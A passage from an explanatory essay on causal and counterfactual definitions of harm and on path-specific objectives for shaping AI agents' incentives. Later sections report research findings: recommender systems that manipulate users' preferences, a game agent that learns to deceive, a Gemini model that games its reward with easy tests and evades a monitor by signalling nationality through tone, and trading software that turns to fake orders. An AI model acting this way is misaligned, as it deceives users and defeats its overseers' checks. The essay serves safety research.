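The problem also arises without soldiers or any duty to help, as in Johansson and Risberg's case of the hundred fans who queue to cure Batman, the last of them with a slightly better pill. The first fan cured him, so the second to the ninety-ninth did not give him their pills. If we hold those facts fixed and remove the first fan's action, the last fan gives him the better pill. So if the default is at least slightly higher than the level Batman reached, the first fan strictly harmed him by curing him. A plain comparison avoids this result, because without her pill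 he would have had an identical one.

Northcott discusses a case that suggests we should instead choose the alternative more carefully. An assassin's captain yells "Fire!" The assassin shoots, but the victim hears the yell, ducks and survives. In one version, the victim was about to escape into a crowd and the assassin would not have fired without an order. The natural alternative is that the captain gave no order. The victim would then have survived anyway, so the yell did not save her. In the other version, the captain was about to give the order by silently raising a finger, and compared with that, the yell did save her.

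A plain comparison gives both answers once we specify the alternative. If we can also hold facts fixed, the yell counts as saving the victim in the first version too, because we can keep the shot and remove the warning. We need to hold facts fixed in the drone case, but doing so here removes a distinction most people would want to make.

### The theft that a colleague makes good

Richens and colleagues also object that the definition can miss real harms. For example, Alice steals Bob's dollar and Eve gives him another. The theft is an actual cause of Bob's outcome, but he ends up with a dollar, as he had at the start. If having a dollar is the default, the definition implies that the theft did not harm him.

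Beckers and colleagues accept this result. They think the opposite view, that stealing is harmful even if someone repays the victim, makes sense only if harm is a moral notion close to blame. They treat harm as morally neutral, because forest fires cause harm too. In their view, Alice's decision to keep her golf clubs harmed Bob because it left him unable to deter a robber and so caused the robbery, but it does not follow that anybody should blame her.

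Their own example of a fire can test this reply. Suppose a fire burns K dollars of Bob's money and Eve replaces it. Nobody is to blame, yet it is natural to say that the fire harmed Bob and that Eve made up for it. If so, the judgement about the theft does not come only from disapproval of thieves. However, one could also say that Bob was harmed in one respect but not overall, and the definition is about overall harm.

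The 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm* refers to the earlier exchange but does not discuss the soldier or the theft again. It concentrates on the two treatments, where its main criticisms are that Richens and colleagues use only the but-for test and compare each drug only with no treatment.

### The cost of searching

Richens and colleagues also object that the definition takes too long to apply. To be sure an action did no harm, we may have to try every alternative action with every set of facts we could hold fixed. A model with twenty variables besides the action and the outcome has about a million such sets, and one with fifty has about a thousand trillion.

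Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. We first have to find an alternative and a set of facts that together lead to a better outcome, a combination that is easy to check but may be hard to find. We then have to make sure that no smaller cause would suffice, which takes no work if the action is a single variable. Once we can answer such questions, we need only a few more to work out the amount of harm. We ask whether it is above or below the middle of the possible range and keep halving.

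These results are about the worst case, and the authors have given several reasons to think that practical cases will be easier. In 2022, they expected models of harm to have few variables. In the journal version, they added that a policymaker could replace a large model with a simpler one. The 2026 revision suggests that large models will often contain symmetries that shorten the search, and that the but-for test, which is fast, is often enough.

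Simplifying a model is risky because it can change the answer. Removing H and K from the drone model changed the answer from harm to no harm. Where the but-for test is enough, the definition has little advantage over the simpler one that Richens and colleagues propose.

Richens and colleagues' main example of a model that the definition can't handle is less convincing. They point out that nobody could list all the possibilities in this model, because a drug's dose and its effect on symptoms can each take any value in a range. But nothing lies between the dose and the effect, so there are no facts to hold fixed, and finding the best dose for a given patient is an ordinary problem of maximising a function. The amount of computation is a more serious problem when many events affect one another, as in a long course of treatment in which each test result influences the next decision.

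### Causal accounts without a formula

Many philosophers who define harming as causing a bad state do not define causation at all. Judith Jarvis Thomson's account, which Northcott discusses, deliberately leaves causation to intuition. This avoids the problem of pre-emption, since we can judge intuitively that the bomb caused the refugees' deaths. Northcott objects that it also leaves less for the theory to explain. If intuition alone settles what caused the harm, it is unclear why the account should mention what would have happened otherwise.

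Northcott also doubts that intuitions about back-up causes are reliable. He compares three cases:

- A fielder catches a baseball that was heading in the direction of the moon, where it could have hurt two astronauts. Without the catch, it would have fallen to the ground. Most people deny that the catch protected the astronauts.
- A hotel guest returns an unused coupon for a free drink. The receptionist gives it to a new guest, who falls ill from the drink. Without it, the receptionist would have used another coupon from a large supply. Most people deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest.
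- A loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before some hired thugs arrive to do the same. Most people agree that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper.

In each case one event takes the place of another that would have had the same effect, so Northcott thinks that the differences in our judgements come from how we describe the cases. He suggests looking for a psychological explanation of the judgements before giving up the counterfactual account. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition treats the three cases alike. If we hold the back-up fixed at not happening, the catch protects the astronauts, the returned coupon makes the guest ill and the loan shark breaks the shopkeeper's legs. This matches most people's judgement only about the loan shark, while a plain comparison matches it in the other two cases, so counting intuitions about these cases does not favour the more complicated definition.

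Johansson and Risberg object that causing a bad state is neither sufficient nor necessary for harming someone. To show that it is not sufficient, they change the case of the hundred fans so that the first fan's pill moves Batman from a terrible condition to a moderately bad one. She causes him to be in a bad state but does not harm him. To show that it is not necessary, they imagine that some of Batman's nerve fibres fire and he feels pain. On a common view in the philosophy of mind, the firing constitutes the pain, as an arrangement of bricks constitutes a wall, rather than causing it. The firing would then harm Batman without causing his bad state.

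On their own account, an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects that person's well-being. They point out that a stock market crash can adversely affect an economy even if another event would otherwise have done as much damage. By the same reasoning, the drone adversely affected the refugees. They don't analyse "adversely affect", because they think we understand it well enough to apply it. That may be true in clear cases, but a modeller cannot use the account to calculate an amount of harm. It also leaves unclear cases unclear, which they consider an advantage.

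### Harm that several events do together

Neil Feit keeps the plain comparison but applies it to more than one event at a time. In *Plural Harm* (2015), he argued that two or more events can together harm someone even if none of them does so individually. The refugees would have lived if neither drone had bombed them, so the two bombings together harmed them. The definition that Beckers and colleagues use has the same result here, because only the pair of bombings is an actual cause.

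The two views disagree about the case of the single drone and the rebels. The rebels never attacked, so an attack cannot be one of the events that did the harm, but they did prepare to attack. If neither the bombing nor the preparations had happened, the refugees would have lived, so on Feit's view these events together harmed them.

One objection is that the preparations had no effect on the refugees, who would have died in the same way at the same moment if the rebels had stayed at home. Another is that the view still does not imply that the bombing by itself harmed anyone, though most people believe it did. A defender can reply that the bombing was part of a harm and that this is enough to condemn it. But on this view the preparations were part of the same harm, so the reply does not explain why the bombing seems so different from them.

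Feit's view is also harder to apply when there is only one agent. When the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes instead of both, the only thing that could have harmed Batman together with the spraying is the Joker's determination to hurt him, which is not obviously an event. A commentator suggested to Johansson and Risberg that this is not really pre-emption, because it doesn't involve one potential cause stopping another. They answer that it is still a counterexample to the plain comparison. The simplest solution is to compare the spraying with leaving Batman alone, which was one of the Joker's options.

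The same solution works for the two drones if one commander controls both. That commander could hold back both bombs, and a plain comparison with that option gives the full harm. If two commanders act independently, each can correctly reason that holding fire alone would save nobody, even though together they kill everyone in the camp.

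## Leaving some causal routes out of the comparison

Richens and colleagues handle back-up causes by choosing in advance which of an action's effects to count. When Alice robs Bob and Eve would otherwise have robbed him, their method counts what the theft did to Bob directly and ignores that it also stopped Eve. In a causal model, an action affects the outcome along routes made of arrows. Total harm includes the effects along every route, while path-specific harm includes only those along the chosen routes.

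One reason to leave out a route is that it runs through somebody else's choice. Eve decides for herself whether to rob Bob, and it would be odd to excuse Alice for robbing him because she did it before Eve could. Another reason is that the agent may have no right to use the route. A news site can get more clicks by recommending articles that its readers like, or by changing their opinions until they are easier to please. Its owners may want the software to use only the first method.

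A researcher may also want to study one mechanism by itself. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy can cause clots too, so the pill also prevents some clots by preventing pregnancy. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know its total effect on her risk. Someone studying what the pill does to the body needs to know its direct effect, which does not depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant.

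Sometimes an agent can close a causal route in reality. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. A drug company may want to know whether its drug would still work if the drug no longer caused headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change the drug's effect. Pearl points out that removing this side effect is different from setting the headache variable to 0, because patients also get headaches for other reasons. In the model, the company would cut the arrow from the drug to the headache and keep the headache's other causes.

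### How to cut a route

Richens and colleagues adapt Pearl's method to harm. For a single background state, it has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline action and mark the arrows to keep.
2. Work out the actual value of every variable.
3. Set the action to the baseline and recompute the other variables in causal order. If an input arrives along a kept arrow, use its new value. If it arrives along a cut arrow, use its actual value.
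4. Compare the person's utility in the recomputed outcome with their actual utility. If the recomputed utility is higher, the difference is the path-specific harm. If it is lower, the difference is a benefit.

When we don't know the background state, we use the formula for total harm but replace the outcome of the baseline action with the outcome from step 3. If we keep every arrow, these two outcomes are the same, so the result is the total harm. Before anyone has acted, there are no actual values to use in step 3, so for each background state we use the values that the action under consideration would produce.

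Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, describe a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. To see the method at work, suppose that nobody comes to class if the lecture is online and everybody comes if it isn't. Coming to class adds 15 marks to a student's score, and having a recording to replay adds 5. With O for putting the lecture online, C for coming to class and S for the score, the equations are:

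- C = 1 − O
- S = 50 + 15 × C + 5 × O

The lecturer puts the lecture online, so students score 55. In class they would have scored 65, so the total harm to each student is 10 marks.

To find the harm that runs through attendance, we cut the arrow from O to S and keep the other two. Setting O to 0 brings the students to class, but the equation for S still uses the actual value of O, which is 1. The score is then 50 + 15 + 5 = 70, and the harm is 15. To find the direct effect, we cut the arrow from O to C instead. Attendance stays at 0, the recording disappears and the score is 50, so the online lecture had a direct benefit of 5.

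In the first of these calculations, O has one value for attendance and another for the score. No actual lecture could be like that, but the equations still give a definite answer. The two results, a harm of 15 and a benefit of 5, add up to the net harm of 10 because the equation for the score adds the two effects. Results do not add up this way when one cause can make another irrelevant.

### The robbery

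In Richens and colleagues' version of the robbery, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. A is 1 if Alice robs him, E is 1 if Eve robs him, and B is 1 if he still has his clubs. Having the clubs is worth 1 to him. The equations are:

- E = 1 − A
- B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

In fact Alice robbed Bob and Eve did not, so A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. To compute the total harm, we set A to 0 and recompute everything. Eve then robs Bob, so E = 1, B is still 0, and the total harm is 0.

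To find the direct harm, we cut the arrow from A to E and set A to 0 again. The equation for E still uses the actual value of A, so E stays at 0. Then B = (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 1. Bob would have kept his clubs, and the direct harm of Alice's theft is 1.

We can also cut the arrow from A to B and keep the route through Eve. The equation for B then still uses A = 1, so Bob has no clubs whatever Eve does, and the harm along this route is 0. The direct harm of 1 and the indirect harm of 0 don't add up to the total harm of 0, because either theft alone is enough to leave Bob without his clubs.

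The same method works for the drone that bombs a refugee camp before the rebels can attack it. If we cut the arrow from the bomb killing the refugees to the rebels killing them, the rebels still kill nobody when we remove the bomb, so the refugees live and the direct harm to each is 1. Holding the rebels' inaction fixed also made the bombing an actual cause. But Beckers and colleagues search for any set of facts that would make the outcome depend on the action, whereas Richens and colleagues require the person asking about harm to name the routes first.

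The answer also depends on which values we hold fixed. Pearl's formula for a direct effect starts from a reference action, switches to another action and holds the other inputs at the values they would have under the reference. If the reference is that Alice leaves Bob alone, Eve would rob him, so her input is 1. Adding Alice's theft takes nothing more from Bob, so its direct effect is 0. Richens and colleagues get a harm of 1 because their reference is what Alice actually did, which makes Eve's input 0.

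Pearl describes a patient with the same structure, who takes aspirin only if treated and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If we start from no treatment, the patient takes no aspirin, so the treatment has no direct effect. If we start from treatment and remove it but keep the aspirin, the patient no longer recovers.

### Preventing something worse

The robbery example suggests that we should leave out effects on other people's choices. But Richens and colleagues describe two cases to show that this is not always right.

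In the first case, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him. Eve is about to take both dollars, but Alice sees her and takes one dollar first. Once someone has robbed Bob, Eve can no longer do so, perhaps because he calls the police. In the second case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him and cannot see Eve, but she has a clear shot at Bob. She shoots him, and he dies painlessly.

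The same equations describe both cases. E is 1 because Eve is present. H is 1 if Alice's theft or shot succeeds, T is 1 if Eve carries out her theft or torture, and Y is Bob's utility.

- H = A
- T = E × (1 − H)
- Y = H + 2 × (1 − H) × (1 − T)

| | The theft | The captive | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice acts | Bob keeps $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Alice does nothing and Eve responds | Bob keeps nothing | Eve tortures Bob to death | 0 |
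| Alice does nothing and Eve's inaction stays fixed | Bob keeps $2 | Bob lives | 2 |

If we count every route, Alice benefits Bob by 1 in both cases. If we cut the arrow from H to T, she harms him by 1 in both. But most people would probably say that Alice the thief harmed Bob, while a philosophical argument that Richens and colleagues cite holds that Alice the shooter did not. No calculation that uses only the equations, the utilities and a fixed set of routes can give both answers. (With a default utility of 2, Beckers and colleagues' definition also treats the cases alike. Alice harms Bob in both but does not strictly harm him in either.)

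Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They argue that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would otherwise have done to him, so leaving that out would make no sense. They think the direct harm of the shooting is a correct answer to a different question, whether shooting someone is harmful regardless of what Eve would do. On their view, whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm is meant.

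They mention psychological research in which people were more likely to attribute harm to someone who caused it directly than to someone who caused it as a side effect. This may explain why we condemn the theft, but Alice causes Bob's death just as directly when she shoots him. Her motive seems to explain the difference better. If Alice had taken Bob's dollar only because she had no other way to protect the second one, we might well say she did him a favour. But then two thefts with the same effects on Bob could differ in harm because of the thief's motive. Someone who wants harm to be a morally neutral measure would do better to report both figures and consider Alice's motive separately.

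### Choosing actions without using a protected route

Cutting routes can also help control how an artificial agent pursues its goal. Carey and colleagues consider software that selects posts for a social media site and receives a reward for each click. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. If users are easier to predict when they are more emotional, the software can get more reward by making them emotional.

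Carey and colleagues say that an agent has a control incentive on a variable if, roughly, it can gain by influencing that variable through its decision. They prove that such an incentive is possible only if the causal diagram contains a route from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. The designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change what they reward the software for. If they reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases its reward.

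Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do damage by manipulating it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, since it may be unethical for designers to decide which beliefs the software should encourage. Another is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid a trader to influence deliberately. Under a path-specific objective, the agent chooses the action with the best effects along routes that avoid the delicate variable.

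They score an action by holding the delicate variable at the value it would have had under a baseline action, while letting the action affect everything else as usual. Suppose a news site can show a reader one of two articles. An angry political article would get 2 clicks today and, by changing the reader's opinions, lead to 5 more next week. A science article would get 3 clicks today and change nothing. If all clicks count, the political article wins by 7 to 3. If the calculation holds the reader's opinions at their baseline, it excludes the 5 later clicks, and the science article wins by 3 to 2.

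Like Pearl's, this calculation starts from the baseline rather than from the action whose effects we want to know. It makes the agent indifferent to one way of gaining utility without measuring harm to the reader, which is useful when nobody can say how much harm a change in opinions does.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate variable would have been. If designers can simulate the whole system, they can work out how the variable would have changed under a policy they trust. If they know only how it tends to change by itself, they can use a rule describing that change. If they expect little change, they can leave it at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, since that would restore the incentive.

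### What the first experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the short path.

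An ordinary agent barged and then took the short path, scoring 10. For the path-specific agent, the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and held it at its present value when scoring an action. In that calculation, barging did not clear the short path, so the agent took the long one and scored 1. On a corrected scale that deducted 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent still scored 1.

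The researchers then made the path-specific agent occasionally act at random, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the water, the agent took the short path, because the person no longer blocked it. It averaged 0.9 on the corrected scale. The agent could therefore respond to a change in the delicate variable without having any reason to cause it.

Their second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles, with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more loyal to the service, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. At regular intervals, the training procedure replaced the worst recommendation systems with copies of the best. This rewarded systems for making their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues removed this reward by scoring each system as if users'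 preferences had followed a baseline.

All three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. Simulating a baseline policy worked slightly better than the other two. The researchers had not protected users' loyalty, so it changed about as much as before, as they intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

But preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The simulation guaranteed this by making users like whatever they saw, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how much real users would change. It does show that an agent can keep changing a variable after losing its incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only for variables that are stable, meaning actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do damage.

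*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

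Without a safeguard, the player learned to defend every time, so the opponent never attacked. This policy averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, but it deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. The researchers then cut the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's during training. The player learned to retreat when weak, which is honest and averages 2.8 points.

In their second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on what the number is. The first player usually gains when the bet is correct but sometimes gains more when it is wrong. The signal affects the first player's gains only through the bet, so with that route cut, no signal was better than any other and the player learned nothing. Another method, called shielding, checked each new policy for deception and kept the last honest policy if the new one was deceptive. It learned the best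 honest strategy in both games because they were small enough to check every possible situation, which would be much harder in a realistic setting.

### Work since 2025

More recent research applies a similar idea to time. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise its rewards over a whole task, so it can gain by acting early to make a later evaluation easier. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) stop rewards for later steps from influencing the training of earlier ones. To keep the agent useful, they also have an overseer reward each action according to how helpful it looks for the rest of the task. They prove that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards, though it still has one on the overseer's approval.

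In one experiment, a version of Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received separate rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better.

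In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to avoid the penalty by conveying nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

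The cut worked only while the overseer's approval was independent of what happened next. When the researchers instead scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, which gave it a new route to the same reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up the concern that the method could turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes.

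MONA also doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, and it can stop an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers did not recommend it for early 2025 systems because they thought those systems posed limited risks. They intended it for later systems whose plans people might no longer be able to evaluate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence on people's preferences instead of removing the incentive for it. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, and sets separate limits on how far the two may diverge in a single step and in total. Unlike a path-specific objective, these limits also apply to accidental drift, such as the drift that random recommendations caused in the 2022 simulation. But they require a way to measure distances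 between preferences and a judgement about how much influence is too much.

### Fair and unfair routes

Researchers on discrimination ask a similar question about a person's sex or race. Pearl quotes a court ruling that the question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and everything else the same. This test leaves out any effect of sex on hiring that runs through qualifications. *Counterfactual fairness*, proposed by Kusner and colleagues in 2017, counts every route from sex to the decision, while path-specific versions count only those that someone has judged unfair. In a set of 4,526 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) attributes women's lower admission rate entirely to their applying to more selective departments. If only the direct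 route from sex to admission is unfair, these data show no discrimination. But *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the route through departments is unfair too if women avoid some departments because society discourages them from applying. To find out whether a rejected woman would have got in as a man, we would then change her sex along both routes and keep her qualifications as they are. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through academic preparation but rejects its effect through access to test coaching. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) leaves such choices to institutions and proposes that they measure the resulting path-specific harm when auditing high-risk systems.

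## How cutting the causal graph goes wrong

The admissions committee accepted one effect of race and rejected another, but nothing in its causal model justified treating them differently. Whether a causal path is legitimate is a moral or legal question, so whoever cuts the graph has to get the answer from outside the model.

### The hired killer

Cutting every route that runs through somebody else's choice works for the stolen golf clubs, because it leaves out the fact that Eve would have taken them if Alice hadn't. But it goes wrong when Alice pays a killer to shoot Bob. In this example, A is 1 if she pays, K is 1 if the killer shoots, and Y is 1 if Bob lives.

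- K = A
- Y = 1 − K

Suppose Alice pays a killer to shoot Bob, and Bob dies. If we count every causal path, she did a harm of 1, because Bob would have lived if she hadn't paid. But her payment (A) leads to his death only through the killer's decision (K). If we cut the arrow from A to K, the killer still shoots when we set A to 0, so the harm is zero. The rule therefore excuses anyone who pays someone else to kill.

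Counting every causal path through other people is sometimes wrong too. Suppose a health inspector truthfully reports that Bob's restaurant has rats, customers stay away, and the restaurant closes. If A is the report, K the customers' decision and Y the restaurant's survival, the equations are the same as before. Most people would hold Alice responsible for Bob's death, but many would deny that the inspector ruined his business.

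Keeping the equations and changing the story shows whether a rule for cutting routes depends on a judgement from outside the model. Analysts can't avoid that judgement, but they can state it before they calculate anything. A court might count routes through people whom the agent paid, threatened or deceived, and cut routes through people who decided freely. Reporting total harm next to path-specific harm also helps. Alice's total harm is 1 and her path-specific harm is 0, so the verdict depends entirely on the decision to cut. Farquhar and colleagues likewise regard the choice of what to protect as a complicated ethical decision.

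### Losses that disappear along with gains

An agent with a path-specific objective ignores both what it could gain and what it could lose through a protected variable. Suppose an action has a direct effect of +3 and an effect of −5 through the protected variable. Its total effect is −2, so doing nothing would be better. An agent that counts only the direct effect scores the action at 3 and takes it.

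Suppose a firm doesn't want its trading software to manipulate the price of a share, so the software ignores its effects on that price. The software makes a sale that earns 3, but the sale lowers the price and the firm loses 5 on the shares it still holds. The firm could detect the problem by comparing the total effect of each chosen action with that of doing nothing.

One fix is to ignore gains that come through the price but still count losses that do. The sale then scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the software does nothing. But suppose the software can also place fake orders, which cost 1 and hold the price up.

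| Option | Direct effect | Effect through the price | Total effect | Score with the price route cut | Score with only gains dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell | 3 | −5 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Sell and place fake orders | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the repair, the software chooses to sell and place fake orders, the kind of manipulation the firm wanted to prevent. An agent that counts losses through a variable has an incentive to control that variable, if only to avoid those losses. So the repair is suitable only where nobody minds the agent acting to prevent a loss.

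For prices, a safer design would let the software rank its options with the route cut and have a separate check veto any action whose total effect is worse than doing nothing. The software would propose the sale, the check would reject it, and the firm would do nothing. After a veto, the software must not move on to its next choice, the sale with fake orders, because that would pass the check. Its training also must not reward it for getting proposals approved, or it could learn to propose the fake orders.

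### Routes that don't add up

The direct and indirect harms of stealing Bob's clubs did not add up to the total harm. The error can be an overestimate or an underestimate, even when the graph stays the same.

Suppose Alice closes a bridge that Bob and a ferry's crew use to get to work. The ferry can't run while the bridge is closed. Getting to work is worth 10 to Bob. He may be able to take either the bridge or the ferry, or he may have to cross the bridge and then take the ferry. We find the harm through the bridge alone by reopening it for Bob but keeping the ferry idle, and the harm through the ferry alone by running the ferry but keeping the bridge closed to Bob.

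| What Bob needs | Harm through the bridge alone | Harm through the ferry alone | Sum | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either the bridge or the ferry | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Both the bridge and the ferry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If Bob needs both, someone who checked the routes one at a time would conclude that closing the bridge didn't harm him. The figures for the separate routes are guaranteed to add up to the total only if the effect along each route doesn't depend on what happens along the other.

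Anyone who reports harm by route should therefore calculate the total as well. We can divide the total between the routes by switching them one at a time, as with the two keys to the safe. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out path-specific effects this way, so they add up to the total, but each route's share still depends on the order in which the routes are switched.

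### Comparing with a world nobody could produce

In the online lecture example, we found the harm caused through attendance by comparing a score of 55 with a score of 70, which neither of the lecturer's options could produce. A lecturer who misread this comparison as advice would expect students to gain 15 marks from a return to the classroom, when they would gain only 10. We can catch this mistake by listing the outcomes of the available actions and checking whether they include the one we compared against.

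Sometimes we can make the comparison real by splitting the action into parts. The lecturer could teach in class and post a recording afterwards. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea for medical research, with nicotine-free cigarettes as one example. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in smoke cause them only in other ways. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the effect of smoking that doesn't run through blood pressure, without requiring anyone to imagine a person who both smokes and doesn't.

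The parts of an action must actually be separate. If students skip class because they expect a recording, posting it also affects attendance, and the average score will be below 70. In other cases, the action has no separate parts. Suppose Alice robs Bob, but Eve would have robbed him if Alice hadn't. The direct harm of Alice's theft compares what happened with a world in which neither of them robs Bob. This measures what Alice's theft took from Bob, not how much better off he would have been if she had left him alone.

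### Actions that change several things at once

Few real actions change only one variable directly, as an intervention does. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) consider a model of whether a person feels wealthy and whether they are happy. Suppose we give this person a large sum of money and tell them it is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, we have intervened only on whether they feel wealthy. A more typical person would mind, so the action would also directly affect their happiness.

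Suppose wealth adds 6 to the person's happiness and guilt takes away 4. A model in which the gift affects only wealth predicts a gain of 6, but the real gain is 2. If we cut the route through wealth, the model implies that the gift has no effect, although guilt still takes away 4.

Heckerman and Shachter argue that this makes the idea of an intervention circular, because we have to know whether the gift affects happiness directly before we can say whether it is an intervention on wealth. They start instead from the decisions a person can actually make, and test whether a decision affects happiness only through wealth. It does not if, in some background state, it changes happiness but leaves wealth unchanged. For example, someone who already feels wealthy would feel no wealthier after the gift but might well feel guilty.

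They apply the test to a doctor who can only recommend a treatment. Under each of two recommendations, the patient may or may not take the treatment and may or may not recover, which gives 16 conceivable background states. In four of these, the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether they take the treatment, for example because the doctor's advice is reassuring. If we can rule out those four, the recommendation affects recovery only through the treatment. But ruling them out requires judgement, because we can't observe the same patient under both recommendations.

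The remedy is to give the real action its own variable, with an arrow to everything it changes directly, before deciding which arrows to cut. On Heckerman and Shachter's account, something is a cause only relative to a decision. They suggest that a person's sex at birth may be a cause of breast cancer relative to a decision about genetic surgery at conception, but not relative to a decision about an operation after birth. Similarly, when a comparison changes an applicant's sex in a model of hiring or admissions, it is unclear what action the change represents.

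### Which variables the model contains

The harm along a route also depends on how much detail the modeller includes. In the model of the robbery, E = 1 − A and B = (1 − A) × (1 − E). If we leave out Eve's variable and substitute her equation into Bob's, we get B = (1 − A) × A, which is 0 for both values of A. The smaller model correctly predicts that Bob loses his clubs whether or not Alice robs him, but it has no route through Eve to cut, so it implies that the theft did no harm.

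Adding a variable can have the same result. If Alice shoots Bob and the model has an arrow straight from the shot to his death, the shot does direct harm. If the modeller adds a variable for the wound, so that the shot causes the death only through the wound, the direct harm is zero, because "direct" means only that the model has no variable in between. It is safer to name what we want to exclude, such as Eve's decision, and to check that the answer stays the same when we add or merge other variables.

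The effect of a cut also depends on which way the arrows point. In a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021), a judge instructs a jury to reason as if the defendant had not taken part in a street brawl. The jurors have seen the defendant's gang tattoo, and they know that everyone in the gang took part. If being in the gang led the defendant to take part, removing the participation leaves the defendant in the gang. If the brawl was an initiation, removing the participation also removes the membership. To work out what the judge's instruction implies, the jurors need to know which caused the other, not just that the two go together.

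A related difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed when we change one variable "all else equal". Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game whose software matches new players with stronger opponents. A new player who loses to an opponent carrying an expensive weapon concludes that the weapon caused the loss and buys it. To stop this manipulation, the company could score the software by what players would have bought if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

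Suppose the opponent can carry a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but works no better. Players learn the same thing about fighting from either, so only their ranking of the swords differs. With the original ranking, they would buy the cheaper sword, and the software has no incentive to show them the flashy one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace, which players use differently from a sword. Someone who loses to a mace both overrates maces and learns how to fight with one.

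| What the player has learnt to use | Player's ranking of weapons | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Inflated | Mace |
| Mace | Original | Never observed |

The software's score depends on the combination that never occurs. If the software assumes purchases follow the ranking, it predicts a longsword and the safeguard works. If it assumes purchases follow what players have learnt, it predicts a mace and keeps manipulating players. Both assumptions fit all the data. Armstrong and Gorman expect this kind of safeguard to generally fail when the protected variable and an unprotected one carry information about each other.

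More data may not help much. With enough players, the software might find a few who learnt to use the mace and kept their original ranking, but these could be unusual people, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices which weapon is stronger. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on what that artist does.

The company could run an experiment that supplies the missing combination, for example by teaching some players to use a mace without having them lose to one. It could also protect what players learn, not just their ranking. Each further protected variable leaves the software fewer ways to increase sales, and once the company has cut every route, choosing opponents at random would work just as well.

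### Disturbing a variable by accident

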